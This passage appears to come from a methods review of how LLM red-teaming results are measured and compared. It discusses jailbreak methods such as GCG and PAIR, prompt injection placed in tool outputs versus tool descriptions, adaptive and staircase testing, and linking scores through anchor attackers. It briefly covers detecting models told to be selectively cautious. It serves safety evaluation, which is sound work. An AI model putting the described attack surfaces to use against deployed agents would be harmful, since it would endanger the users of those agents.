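| Attacker's strength, b | ASR, C | ASR, D | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7% | 31% | C |
| 0 | 35% | 50% | C |
| 1 | 80% | 69% | D |
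| 2 | 97% | 83% | D |

The two curves cross at b = 0.5, where both ASRs are 60%. An attacker of strength 0 gives nearly the best precision, and about 180 trials per target would give an 80% chance of detecting that C is safer against that attacker. But a customer who expects attackers of strength 1 or more should choose D.

Slopes can differ because one model's weaknesses are spread evenly across goals and another's are concentrated in a few. Suppose each try against the first model succeeds 5% of the time on every goal, while each try against the second succeeds half the time on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest. With one try per goal, the ASR is 5% for the first model and 10% for the second. With ten tries, the order reverses, and the ASR is 40% for the first model and 20% for the second.

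### Weaknesses that only some models have

The order can also change when an attack exploits a weakness that only some models have. Test designers call this differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. For example, a maths question about cricket may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game. In red-teaming, each model can count as its own group because the tester can attack it hundreds of times.

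Suppose model F is one unit more robust than model E. An ordinary attack with a discrimination of 1 that succeeds half the time against E will succeed 27% of the time against F. Now suppose a second attack also succeeds half the time against E but exploits a flaw in F that lowers F's robustness to it by two units. It will succeed 73% of the time against F. A single robustness score for each model can't account for both results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors across safety benchmarks, which is another reason to doubt that one score is enough.

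Ehghaghi and colleagues, who measured attackers' effort in computing power, found a reversal that looks like this. They compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version that had extra safety training. These are the ASRs within ten queries:

| Attack | HarmBench: Qwen3-4B | HarmBench: SafeRL | JailbreakBench: Qwen3-4B | JailbreakBench: SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, which uses the target's weights | 36% | 67% | 28% | 63% |
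| PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites prompts | 98% | 75% | 96% | 74% |
| JailBroken, which uses fixed templates | 86% | 83% | 83% | 84% |

SafeRL was safer than the original model against PAIR, about the same against templates, and much easier to break with GCG. The pattern is the same on both benchmarks, though the benchmarks share some goals. The researchers suggest that the safety training used harmful prompts in ordinary language, while GCG produces text unlike anything in that training. This could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why SafeRL did worse than the original.

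The reversal doesn't show what a stronger attacker of the same kind would do, because GCG and PAIR are different kinds of attack. GCG has more access to the target and uses far more computation than PAIR, yet its attack success rate is lower against both models.

The PAIR results are also less certain than they look, because the judge was given PAIR's rewritten prompt instead of the original goal, and rewriting can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. In one of the paper's examples, from a different model, the judge recorded a success when the model explained how to share open-source software. If this happened often, PAIR's figures would partly measure how readily each model answers harmless questions.

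The study's four versions of Tulu 3, by contrast, kept the same order under all three attacks on HarmBench, although two of them were nearly tied under GCG.

### Telling a real reversal from noise

A reversal is convincing if each attacker clearly separates the two models, in opposite directions. To check this, the tester calculates the gap in ASR under each attacker with a 95% confidence interval. One interval should lie entirely above zero and the other entirely below it. With n goals per model, the standard error of each gap is

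√(p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₂(1−p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' ASRs. If the 200 HarmBench goals are independent, SafeRL's ASR is 31 points higher than the original's under GCG, with an interval of 22 to 40. Under PAIR it is 23 points lower, with an interval of 17 to 29. The reversal in the recorded rates is therefore much too large to be chance, whatever the judge's mistakes. Both models faced the same goals, so comparing them goal by goal would probably make the intervals narrower.

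A test for interaction checks whether the gap between the models depends on the attacker. It compares d₁, the gap in log-odds under one attacker, with d₂, the gap under another, subtracting the models in the same order. If changing the attacker shifts both models' log-odds equally, d₂ − d₁ is zero. The standard error of this difference is the square root of the sum of 1/(np(1−p)) over the four measured rates, where n is the sample size for rate p. For the two Qwen3 models, the gap is 1.28 under GCG and −2.79 under PAIR. These gaps differ by about 4.1, which is seven times the standard error of 0.57.

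The test uses log-odds because gaps in percentage points shrink near 0% and 100% even when nothing else changes. An interaction can occur without a reversal, since a stronger attacker could widen the gap between two models without changing their order, so the tester also needs the separate intervals.

False reversals are common near the floor and ceiling. In the opening example, A is safer than B under every attacker. With 300 requests per model, a test would rank them in the wrong order about 12% of the time with the weak attacker, less than once in a million times with the middling one, and about 17% of the time with the strong one. A tester who switched from the middling attacker to the strong one would therefore see a false reversal about 17% of the time. If every pair in a comparison of 13 models were like A and B, about 13 of the 78 pairs would appear to reverse.

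Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models, and their results include two apparent reversals in the models' order that may well be noise. Vicuna had the highest ASR under seven of the attacks, according to their language-model judge. The eighth succeeded on 32% of goals against Vicuna and 50% against Qwen3-8B, but with only 50 goals, the 95% interval for that gap runs from −1 to 37 points. Llama 2 had a lower ASR than Qwen3-8B under all but one attack, which succeeded once against Llama 2 and never against Qwen3-8B.

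Models with nearly equal attack success rates can change order whether those rates are high or low. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) used the same 200 attack prompts on four target models and found that the rates for GPT-OSS and Llama 3 were only 0.42 standard errors apart. If another attacker reversed their order, the reversal might be due to chance.

### The same attack in a different place

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) changed only where an attack reached the model. They tested 13 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that use tools. For each task, they put the same malicious instruction either in the data a tool returned or in the tool's description.

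Moving the instruction from the data to the description reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%, 95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank in one test barely predicted its rank in the other. The attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and fell from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1.

At least one of those two models is in 19 of the 35 pairs that reversed. Among the other 11 models, 16 of 55 pairs (29%) reversed. Some of the reversals are between nearly tied models. If attempts are independent, the rates and sample sizes in the paper's appendix put 21 of the 35 reversed pairs (27% of all 78 pairs) at least two standard errors apart in both tests.

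The researchers also used all 6,830 attempts to test for an interaction, meaning that the effect of moving the instruction differed between AI models. They compared a statistical model in which the effect was the same for every AI model with one in which it could vary. The second fitted far better, with a test statistic of 1,036, when chance alone would give about 12. Attempts on the same task are related, which probably inflates the statistic, but even a tenth of that value would be strong evidence of an interaction.

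Moving the instruction from the data to the description changed the kind of attack but had little effect on its average strength, with the average ASR falling from 37.5% to 31.5%. If the attack had only become weaker, every model's ASR would have fallen, but Gemini 3 Flash's rose by 66 points. Testing with a stronger attacker in one place wouldn't necessarily show how models rank in the other.

Whether a model was more vulnerable to malicious instructions in the data or in the description was fairly consistent across the benchmark's four areas: banking, Slack, travel and office work. Sakib and colleagues used the results from three areas to predict which would be more effective in the fourth, and were right 76.9% of the time. With only 13 models, the 95% interval is wide, from 59.6% to 92.3%. They also used one main template for the malicious instructions, so a different template might produce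 different rankings.

The same problem affects comparisons of defences. On a subset of three models, repeating the user's request lowered the ASR from 18.1% to 10.4% when the instruction was in the data. When the instruction was in the description, the ASR was 51.1% without the defence and 54.6% with it. A filter that withheld tools from the agents reduced both rates to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

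### Changing only the attacker's strength

An experiment that isolates strength would change one setting, such as the number of attempts or the size of the attacker model within one family, and keep the attack method, access to the target, goals and judge the same. Every ASR should be well away from 0% and 100%. Suppose two models' log-odds of attack success differ by 0.6 under a weaker attacker, and by the same amount in the opposite direction under a stronger one. With ASRs near 50%, about 230 well-matched goals per model with each attacker would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting both gaps.

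Tests of image classifiers come close to this design, because the tester can strengthen an attack just by allowing larger changes to the image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 defended classifiers this way, with 1,000 images per test. They show two pairs of classifiers whose order reverses only when the changes are larger than the standard limit.

One pair of models classifies small photographs. At the standard limit on the overall size of the change, the classifier trained against one type of change kept an accuracy of 70.3%, and the one trained against three types kept 58.9%. That gap is more than five standard errors, but the order reversed when the attacker could make larger changes. Averaged over the full range of sizes, the two scored almost the same, at 59.5 and 60.4 out of 100. The classifier trained against three types must therefore have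 gained about as much at larger sizes as it lost at smaller ones, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

The models in the other pair classify larger photographs from the ImageNet dataset, with a limit on how far each colour value can change. This was the only pair under this type of limit whose order the researchers saw reverse beyond the standard setting.

Scionis and colleagues also report many smaller changes in rank. As the limit on overall change varied, 17 of the 20 classifiers for small photographs moved by at least five places. The researchers don't give confidence intervals for these moves, and some probably come from very small or very large limits, where many classifiers have similar accuracy. Changing the type of limit, rather than its size, could matter even more. One classifier ranked first out of 20 with a limit on each colour value but 16th with a limit on overall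 change.

With language models, the simplest way to change only the attacker's strength is to vary the number of attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that under PAIR, the original Qwen3-4B was harder to break than SafeRL when the attacker had little compute, but SafeRL was harder to break when the attacker had more. The attacker model, goals and judge stayed the same, so strength alone seems to have reversed the order. But the researchers don't report a significance test for the gap at low budgets, and the judge's view of the rewritten prompts could have affected the results at both low and high budgets.

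In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the attacker's size instead. They ran the same attack method with Mistral Small and Mistral Large against six targets, allowing five runs of up to 20 queries for each task. Their HarmBench results differ in steps of 1.1 percentage points, which implies about 90 tasks.

Two of the 15 pairs of targets changed order on HarmBench. In one pair, the smaller attacker had an ASR of 17.8% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 31.1% against Llama 3 70B, while the larger attacker had 27.8% against Claude and 26.7% against Llama. The larger attacker's two rates are only 1.1 points apart, with a 95% interval of about 13 points either way. The gap between the two models changed by about 1.6 standard errors, so the reversal could easily be chance. The other pair, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, was less than five points apart under both attackers.

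On a second benchmark, which appears to have only 15 tasks, six of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The attackers and targets were the same as on the first, so much of the difference between the results is probably due to the smaller sample. Neither benchmark is a strong test of whether attacker strength matters, because the larger attacker raised the average attack success rate on HarmBench only from 25% to 29%.

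The Gemini attackers that Kurakin and colleagues tested cover a wider range, with average ASRs from 58% to 77%. When the most capable attacker replaced the least capable one, two of the 21 pairs of targets changed order and one became a tie. The reversed pairs were only two and three points apart with the most capable attacker, well within the noise for 100 scenarios. Many of the other pairs were already far apart, so the experiment gives better evidence that large differences between models persist under a stronger attacker than it gives for small differences.

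Panfilov and colleagues have data for a much larger test, with more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Their published chart shows the highest ASR that any of their attack methods achieved for each pair, so a more capable attacker's higher ASR might come from a different method. Separate results for each method would show whether targets keep their order as the attacker becomes more capable.

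## How adaptive difficulty selection works and what it saves

Testers can adjust the attacker's strength as they go, giving harder tests to a target that keeps resisting and easier ones to a target that keeps failing. Exam boards already do this and call it computerized adaptive testing. Researchers have recently tried it on AI safety benchmarks and report using up to 99.9% fewer prompts. They chose among fixed prompts, though, and choosing among live attackers is harder.

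### Five steps worked by hand

An adaptive test needs a pool of prompts whose difficulty and discrimination the tester already knows. To get these numbers, the tester runs the whole pool on many earlier models and fits the two-parameter model to the results, which is known as calibration. Each new target then goes through a loop:

1. Start with an estimate of the target's robustness, usually 0.
2. Give the target the unused prompt that provides the most information at that estimate.
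3. Record whether the target resists, and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the standard error falls below a chosen limit.

Spagliardi and colleagues estimate robustness as the most probable θ, given the results so far and a prior, which is an assumption about where robustness usually lies. Their prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable θ then satisfies

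θ = Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ),

where xⱼ is 1 if the target resisted prompt j and 0 if it complied, and Pⱼ is the probability of resisting at that θ. Each refusal pushes the estimate up, each failure pushes it down, and surprising results push hardest. The prior pulls the estimate towards 0. The standard error is 1/√(1 + Σaⱼ²Pⱼ(1−Pⱼ)), where the 1 comes from the prior.

Suppose every prompt has a discrimination of 2, and the pool has prompts at every tenth of a unit of difficulty. The first prompt has difficulty 0, and the target resists it. The new estimate must satisfy θ = 2(1 − P), which gives θ = 0.52 and P = 0.74. The standard error is 1/√(1 + 4 × 0.74 × 0.26), or 0.75. The most informative prompt is now the one with difficulty 0.5.

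| Prompt | Difficulty | Result | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Resists | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Resists | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Complies | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Resists | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Complies | 0.65 | 0.42 |

About six more prompts would bring the standard error down to 0.3, for a total of 11. A tester choosing prompts at random would need about 31 if the pool were spread evenly between −3 and 3.

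The limit should depend on the comparison. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.6 between two targets, each estimate needs a standard error of about 0.15. That takes roughly 44 well-matched prompts per target if their discrimination is 2, or the 174 calculated earlier if it is 1.

### A staircase needs no calibration

Hearing researchers use a simpler method. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) explains how to find the volume at which a listener hears a sound half the time. The tester turns the volume down one step after each sound the listener hears and up one step after each miss. The volume soon stays close to that level.

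A red-teamer could do the same with attackers numbered from weakest to strongest, moving to a weaker one after each success and a stronger one after each failure. Suppose attacker 3 fails, 4 fails, 5 succeeds, 4 succeeds, 3 fails, 4 succeeds and 3 fails. The direction changes at 5, 3, 4 and 3, and these turning points average 3.75. If the attackers are evenly spaced in strength, one slightly weaker than attacker 4 would therefore have an attack success rate (ASR) of about 50%. Levitt recommends continuing for at least six or eight turning points.

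Other rules make the staircase settle at a different ASR. If the tester moves to a weaker attacker only after two successes in a row, and to a stronger one after any failure, it settles where the chance of two successes in a row is 50%, which is an ASR of √0.5, or 70.7%. Requiring three successes in a row gives 79.4%, and requiring four gives 84.1%. The three-success rule would suit a ladder on which each rung doubles the number of attempts, because the most informative ASR is about 80% when only the number of attempts varies.

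Step size matters most at the start. Levitt reports that, in a version of the method where steps shrink as the test goes on, a first step twice the ideal size reduces efficiency by 25%, while one half the ideal size eliminates nearly all of it. A tester who is unsure of the ideal size is therefore safer starting with large steps.

A staircase requires only that success becomes more likely as the attacker gets stronger. This might not hold on a ladder that mixes different kinds of attack, since GCG beat PAIR against one version of Qwen3-4B and lost to it against the other. It is more likely to hold when rungs differ only in attempt budget or in the size of the attacker model. A staircase also ignores differences between goals. If the tester draws goals at random, the staircase can settle at an average ASR of 50% while many individual goals are far too easy or too hard to be informative. A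 calibrated adaptive test avoids this by matching each prompt to the target.

### From capability tests to safety benchmarks

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive testing to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They calibrated six capability benchmarks on 102 models, then tested six other models at many points during training.

The results were checked by using scores on one benchmark to predict an AI model's rank on another that measures the same ability. With ten random questions, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring the random questions with the two-parameter model reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3 places, in the same order, so the choice of questions hardly mattered.

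Hofmann and colleagues also tried stopping once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The number of questions needed ranged from about 20 to more than 80 during one model's training, so any fixed number would have wasted questions at some points or given imprecise estimates at others.

Spagliardi and colleagues used the same method on six safety benchmarks. They held out ten models, calibrated the prompts on the rest, and checked how closely a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of the ten. They repeated this with 70 to 100 random splits of the models. The table gives the average rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical:

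| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Prompts used | Adaptive choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The 99.9% saving comes from the AIR-Bench result. But 38 random prompts from the same benchmark gave a correlation of 0.93, and using 38 prompts instead of 5,694 already saves 99.3%. Most of the saving therefore comes from using fewer prompts rather than from choosing them well.

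A correlation of 0.91 also leaves room for many ranking errors. If a short test swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down a list of ten models, the correlation would still be 0.94. Six prompts can separate the safest models from the least safe, but they can't reliably order models that are similarly safe.

On HarmBench, adaptive choice made no real difference. On SafetyBench, it was ahead with 19 prompts, at about 0.71 against 0.46, but far behind with 3,000. The scoring can't explain the shortfall, because random prompts scored with the same statistical model also reached 0.97. One likely cause is that only 19 models were available to calibrate 11,435 prompts, so many prompts must have looked highly discriminating by luck. This can't be the whole explanation, because adaptive choice was still slightly ahead on WMDP, which had equally few models. The selection may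 also have been too narrow, since a fixed set of prompts chosen to cover the full range of difficulty reached 0.91 on SafetyBench.

Variation in discrimination between prompts isn't a reliable guide to whether adaptive choice will help on a benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive choice to help most where discrimination varies most, but SimpleSafetyTests had the least variation and a large gain, while SafetyBench had nearly the most variation and a large loss.

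Fixed sets also did well on some other benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, the best fixed set of six prompts had a correlation of 0.89, almost as high as the adaptive test's. Every model also answered the same prompts, which makes the results easier to compare.

### Can the scale separate 67 very safe models?

Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that the robustness scale can separate models whose raw scores are too close to tell apart. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, and their robustness estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The researchers give the example of two models that scored 0.957 and 0.999, but the raw scores are enough to tell these apart, since they mean 43 failures against 1 in 1,000 prompts. The estimates ranked the models in almost the same order as the raw scores, so any extra resolution would have to come from models that scored between those two.

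The paper gives no standard errors for these estimates, but its formulas allow a rough calculation. Suppose every prompt has a discrimination of 1. The most probable θ then equals the number of failures predicted at that θ minus the number that occurred. A model at 6.06 with one actual failure must therefore have about 7 predicted failures, and a model at 1.19 with 43 actual failures must have about 44.

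The prior therefore lowers the top estimate sharply and barely changes the bottom one, so it narrows the range rather than creating it. Without the prior, though, a model with no failures would have an infinite estimate. The prior also fits these models badly. It implies that about 9 of the 77 should lie above 1.19, but at least 67 do. The reported gap of "nearly five standard units" is therefore not a gap of nearly five standard deviations among real models.

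The same formulas give a standard error of at least 0.15 at the bottom of the range and at least 0.35 at the top. The 0.35 is too low, because it counts the 7 predicted failures as if they had happened. Without the prior, the estimate at the top would be based on a single failure, and its standard error would be at least 1.

The benchmark can sort the 67 models by failure count into roughly four to eight groups, and the order within each group is mostly noise. If two models fail on different prompts, a test at the 5% level can separate 1 failure from 8, 8 from 20, and 20 from 36, so the range from 1 to 43 failures contains only four distinguishable levels. If the less safe model fails on every prompt that the safer one fails on, six extra failures are enough, so the range contains eight. Giving more weight to failures on highly discriminating prompts could improve the sorting, but only if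 the estimates of discrimination are reliable.

### More models and steadier estimates

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had more models to calibrate with, up to 192 across eight benchmarks. In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated on three-quarters of the models and tested on the rest. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen prompts predicted a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The resulting model rankings had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full-benchmark rankings. With 25 prompts, the reduction in error shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

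The HarmBench result seems to conflict with Spagliardi and colleagues' finding of no gain on that benchmark. But the two teams measured success differently, one by the error in predicted scores and the other by rank correlation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also had more than twice as many HarmBench results to calibrate with, and they took more care to prevent extreme estimates of discrimination.

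Those extremes are a particular problem for adaptive tests. If all the safer calibration models happen to resist a prompt and all the others comply, the prompt's best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Adaptive selection favours high discrimination, because information rises with its square, so it tends to pick the prompts whose discrimination is most overestimated. In the split-half check described earlier, the top HarmBench prompts kept 38% of their apparent discrimination with a standard fit and 76% with the adjusted one.

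Inflated discrimination estimates also make an adaptive test stop too soon, because they make the calculated standard error too small. If true discrimination is 76% of the estimate, the real standard error is about 1.3 times the calculated one. At 38%, it is about 2.6 times. Exam boards can largely avoid this because thousands of people take their tests. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmark data often doesn't meet the conditions of human testing.

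Choosing prompts well also can't fix a badly defined score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors behind the eight benchmarks: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of context-dependent harm. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The average of all eight scores therefore mixes opposing tendencies, and 25 random prompts reproduced its ranking with a correlation of only 0.65. Reversing the direction of OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation to 0.82, a bigger improvement than any method of choosing prompts achieved on the original average.

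A short adaptive test would also make it much harder to detect a model that is being especially cautious on only some of the prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave this way and caught at least 80% of cases by looking for unlikely patterns, such as a model failing easy prompts while passing hard ones. Their main check used 196 HarmBench prompts of varied difficulty, whereas ten prompts that all match the target's robustness would include few easy or hard ones to compare.

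### Old calibrations and new models

Both safety studies held out models at random, so the calibration group included models about as new and as safe as those being tested. A developer's task is harder because a new model may be more robust than any in the calibration group.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests this situation on seven capability datasets, calibrating on the weaker models (the bottom half or the bottom 70%) and evaluating on the top 30%. A random sample of questions beat every method of selecting or weighting questions except one, which was not clearly better than random. Safety benchmarks may behave differently, but random splits probably overstate the savings for a new generation of models.

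Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the calibration regularly. One reason is that the fitted statistical model gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the calibration models could answer. A stronger new model soon reaches those questions, and the test can't tell which are harder. For safety tests, updating the calibration means running some prompts on each new model even when other prompts would be more informative about it.

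### From fixed prompts to live attackers

None of these studies chooses among live attackers. A fixed prompt can keep the same difficulty throughout a test, but an attacker that learns has no single difficulty because it gets stronger as it goes. *Red-TTT* (2026) compares an attacker that learns during each attack with a frozen version that gets the same number of attempts. The learning attacker had a higher success rate in every set-up tested, and it achieved some goals that the frozen one never did.

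The tester can still use the adaptive loop by treating a whole attack as one item. *Red-TTT* resets its attacker before each new goal, so nothing it learns from one goal affects the next. If the attacker always has the same starting point and the same limit on attempts, its difficulty for each goal is stable, even though it improves between its first try and its last. Without the reset, the attacker would get stronger during the test, and the target would seem to become less robust.

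A staircase handles gradual change better because its level moves with the attacker's strength. Levitt also describes a check for whether earlier results affect later ones. The tester runs two identical staircases at once, using one for trials that follow a success and the other for trials that follow a failure. If the two settle at clearly different levels, the trials aren't independent. In red-teaming, this might reveal an attacker that carries lessons from one goal to the next.

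The tester also needs attackers of several strengths, but developers mostly try to build strong ones. Wallace and colleagues wanted GPT-Red to be as effective as possible against any target, including models it had not trained against. Copies saved earlier in such an attacker's training might serve as the weaker attackers.

The savings in trials would be smaller than with fixed prompts. In the earlier example of a target with robustness −3, 100 trials with each of three attackers gave a standard error of 0.18. About 120 trials with the matching attacker alone would give the same standard error, which saves 60% of the trials, minus a few to find the right attacker. Savings of 99% are possible only with a pool of thousands of largely redundant prompts. But each trial costs far more with a live attacker, so saving 60% of them could save more money than saving 99% of fixed prompts. Spagliardi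 and colleagues paid about $100 to collect some 370,000 answers on SafetyBench and WMDP, while a single attack can involve hundreds of queries to the target.

The closest thing to adapting the attacks themselves is GETA, a system that writes new test items at a difficulty matched to each target. In *Raising the Bar*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write items on social bias, ethics and toxicity at a requested difficulty. In each of ten rounds, it wrote 100 items for each of eight targets, aiming for the target's estimated level. The researchers then worked out the items' actual difficulty from all eight targets' answers. For each target, the ten items closest to the requested difficulty counted towards its score, and those that missed by a wide margin became training data for the item writer.

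GETA separated models that had scored about equally on a fixed set of questions. The researchers also tried two automated red-teaming methods that don't adjust their difficulty, and all the targets scored near zero on safety, meaning attack success was near its maximum.

GETA showed no clear benefit from writing new items instead of choosing from a fixed pool. Its agreement with outside safety leaderboards, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89 with new items and 0.86 with the fixed pool. On unfamiliar questions about the same topics, the fixed pool scored higher, at 0.83 against 0.79. With only eight targets, neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better.

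GETA's estimate for each target uses only about 150 items, but finding the difficulty of the new items takes around 64,000 answers across the eight targets, not counting repeats. A newly generated attack would also need extra testing, because the tester can't know its difficulty until it has run against several models. With live attackers, each of those runs could be a whole campaign.

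## Whether models that faced different attackers can be compared

The main objection to giving each model its own attacker is that the resulting attack success rates (ASRs) may not show which model is more robust. Suppose a tester adjusts the attacker for each model until it succeeds half the time. Models G and H will then both have an ASR of 50%, even if H is more robust and needed a much stronger attacker to reach that figure.

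Chouldechova and colleagues treat a measured ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, and the threat model determines which probability that is. Their threat model consists of a definition of success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's method and resources. Changing the attacker changes the conditions, so the scores for G and H estimate different probabilities. They compare this to a medical trial that sets two-year survival on a new treatment against three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients wouldn't make that comparison fair.

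They set two conditions for a fair comparison. The underlying probabilities have to be worth comparing, and they may not be if the models faced different attackers. The measured rates also have to be valid estimates of those probabilities, and badly chosen goals or judge errors can make them invalid.

### Scores that measure different things

Huang and colleagues broke the first condition by comparing 392 responses per goal with a single response from a rival method, GCG. GCG had produced 500 candidate attacks for each goal, but they tested only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that testing 392 of the 500 would have been fairer.

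They also reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models. Huang and colleagues had credited their high ASR to varying the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. In the rerun, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time at almost every setting, but the chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose with randomness. More randomness lowered a single response's chance of success on many goals but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero on others, and even a small chance per response can make at least one success likely in 49 tries.

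A study of 17 jailbreak methods provides a second example. It counted a jailbreak as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked, but it tried the plain requests it used as a baseline only once each. On Llama 2 7B, 31% of those plain requests succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, with the model's sampling set to be very random, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

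The requests in that study were also a problem. Some in the adult-content category asked only for tips on using dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that answers the others may not be unsafe.

A tester can compare models fairly even if each faced a different attacker. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. Similarly, a tester can compare models by fixing the attacker and measuring each model's ASR, or by fixing the ASR at 50% and measuring how strong the attacker had to be. The second approach is simple when attackers differ only in their number of tries, because those numbers can be compared directly. If the attackers use different models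 or methods, the tester first has to put their strengths on one scale.

Without such a scale, the safest course is to keep the results separate. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited the total change an attack could make to an image. At their standard limit for small photographs, one attack succeeded about 96% of the time against ordinary classifiers, but only 9% and 12% of the time against two trained to resist attacks. Because these rates were so close to zero, they tested those two again with a limit three times as large. They "never pooled" the extra results, which they used only to study each classifier separately, and they compared classifiers at the standard limit.

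### Linking results with anchor attackers

Models can sometimes be compared even if they weren't all tested with the same procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing a system for toxic speech in Canada, which requires different prompts in English and French but one definition of toxicity. Exam boards make different versions of a test comparable by including some of the same questions in each. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) argues, in discussing tests of reasoning, that item response theory can make AI systems comparable in the same way when they have taken different tests.

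In red-teaming, the shared questions are anchor attackers, which are frozen attackers that the tester runs on every model. Suppose every attacker has a discrimination of 1, and the tester gets these ASRs:

| Attacker | ASR, G | ASR, H |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | not run |
| Anchor | 73% | 27% |
| Strong | not run | 50% |

The log-odds of resisting the anchor are −1 for G and 1 for H, so H is 2 units more robust. An attacker that succeeds half the time has a strength equal to its target's robustness, so the strong attacker is 2 units stronger than the weak one. In the two pairings that weren't tested, the strong attacker should succeed about 88% of the time against G, and the weak one about 12% of the time against H.

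The tester would have found the same gap between G and H with the anchor alone, because the other two attackers' results show only how strong those attackers are. Matched attackers make the comparison more precise only if the tester already knows from other models how strong they are. Suppose ten reference models have faced both attackers, and the results put the strong one 2 units above the weak one. The tester could then run only the weak attacker on G and only the strong one on H and, if both ASRs were 50%, conclude that H is 2 units more robust.

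Whether linking is worth the effort depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose each attacker makes 200 trials against each model it faces, and the reference models lie halfway between G and H. With matched attackers and ten reference models, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.21. A single anchor at the same midpoint does nearly as well, at 0.23. If G and H were 6 units apart, the standard error would be 0.25 with ten reference models and 0.47 with one anchor. Linking is therefore most useful for comparing models from different generations.

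*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links the parts of a benchmark through models that took several of them. This linking is easier with AI models than with pupils, because models can answer every question in a large pool and pupils rarely can. The paper's calibration used between 3,467 and 4,680 models per benchmark, probably far more than a red-teamer with expensive live attackers would have.

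In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a linked scale for skills that include refusing harmful requests. They collected 40 responses to every prompt from each of nine reference models, estimated the prompts' difficulties, and kept those difficulties fixed when testing new models. If a new model falls outside the range of the scale, a search program writes prompts that the new model passes about half the time. The nine reference models then answer these new prompts, which places the prompts on the original scale.

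The scale has a limited range. If a prompt is 5 units too hard for the best reference model, that model will pass it 0.7% of the time and has a 76% chance of failing all 40 tries. If it fails them all, the tester learns that the prompt is very hard but not how hard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their nine models may not cover the range of future ones.

They also assume that all prompts have the same discrimination, so in theory the comparison doesn't depend on which prompts each model faced. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varies about tenfold within safety benchmarks. A tester can let discrimination vary, but the scores then depend on how well the tester has estimated it. *Position* points out that two models with the same number of correct answers can then get different scores if their mistakes fall on questions with different discrimination.

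### When an anchor is unusually effective against one model

Now suppose the anchor exploits a flaw that only H has, which lowers H's robustness to the anchor by 2 units. The anchor's ASR against H rises to 73%, the same as against G. The linked results show G and H as equally robust, and the weak and strong attackers as equally strong. The table contains no evidence against these false conclusions, and more trials would only make the tester more confident in them.

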